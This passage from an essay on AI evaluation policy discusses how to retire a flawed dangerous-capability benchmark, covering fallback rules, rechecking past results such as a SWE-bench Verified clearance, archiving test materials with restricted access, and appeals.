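| Successor | The replacement and who has audited it | SWE-bench Pro, checked for leaks |
| Fallback | The rule until the successor is ready | None for safety decisions |
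| Past results | Which decisions relied on the test and whether they stand | Recent gains no longer reflect real ability |
| Archive | What it will keep and who may use it | Not mentioned |
| Appeal | Who can object, to whom and by when | Not mentioned |

A threshold benchmark may need two retirement dates, one for when it stops clearing models and a later one for when it stops triggering safeguards. LIBOR's users had years to prepare for its end, but an administrator that learns a danger test fails to detect dangerous models should stop using it to clear models that day. It can keep applying safeguards to models that reach the old cutoff until the successor test takes over, ideally after running both tests in parallel. If retiring the benchmark would loosen the rules, it needs the same independent approval as any other change that loosens them.

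Past results need separate attention because a fault in a benchmark can undermine old clearances. Anthropic's check of Claude Opus 4 used 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified, of which the model solved 16.6 on average. If nine of the 42 were impossible and the model solved none of those, it solved just over half of the rest, enough to reach the cutoff. OpenAI's audit doesn't show how many of Anthropic's 42 problems were faulty, and the score was only part of Anthropic's evidence, but a developer should still check its past results when a benchmark is retired. If the fault was leaked answers, earlier clearances are mostly still valid, but results that triggered safeguards may need another look.

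The archive should contain the tasks, harness, grading software and models' answers, so that researchers can rerun the test and investigators can examine past release decisions. If the benchmark tests dangerous knowledge, the administrator should restrict access to the archive even after the benchmark is retired.

Developers should be able to appeal a fallback they consider too strict, and outside researchers or groups representing people at risk should be able to appeal one they consider too lenient. The administrator should name a contact and a deadline for the decision. While an appeal is pending, a model should keep any safeguard that either the old rule or the fallback requires, so that nobody gains by prolonging the dispute.
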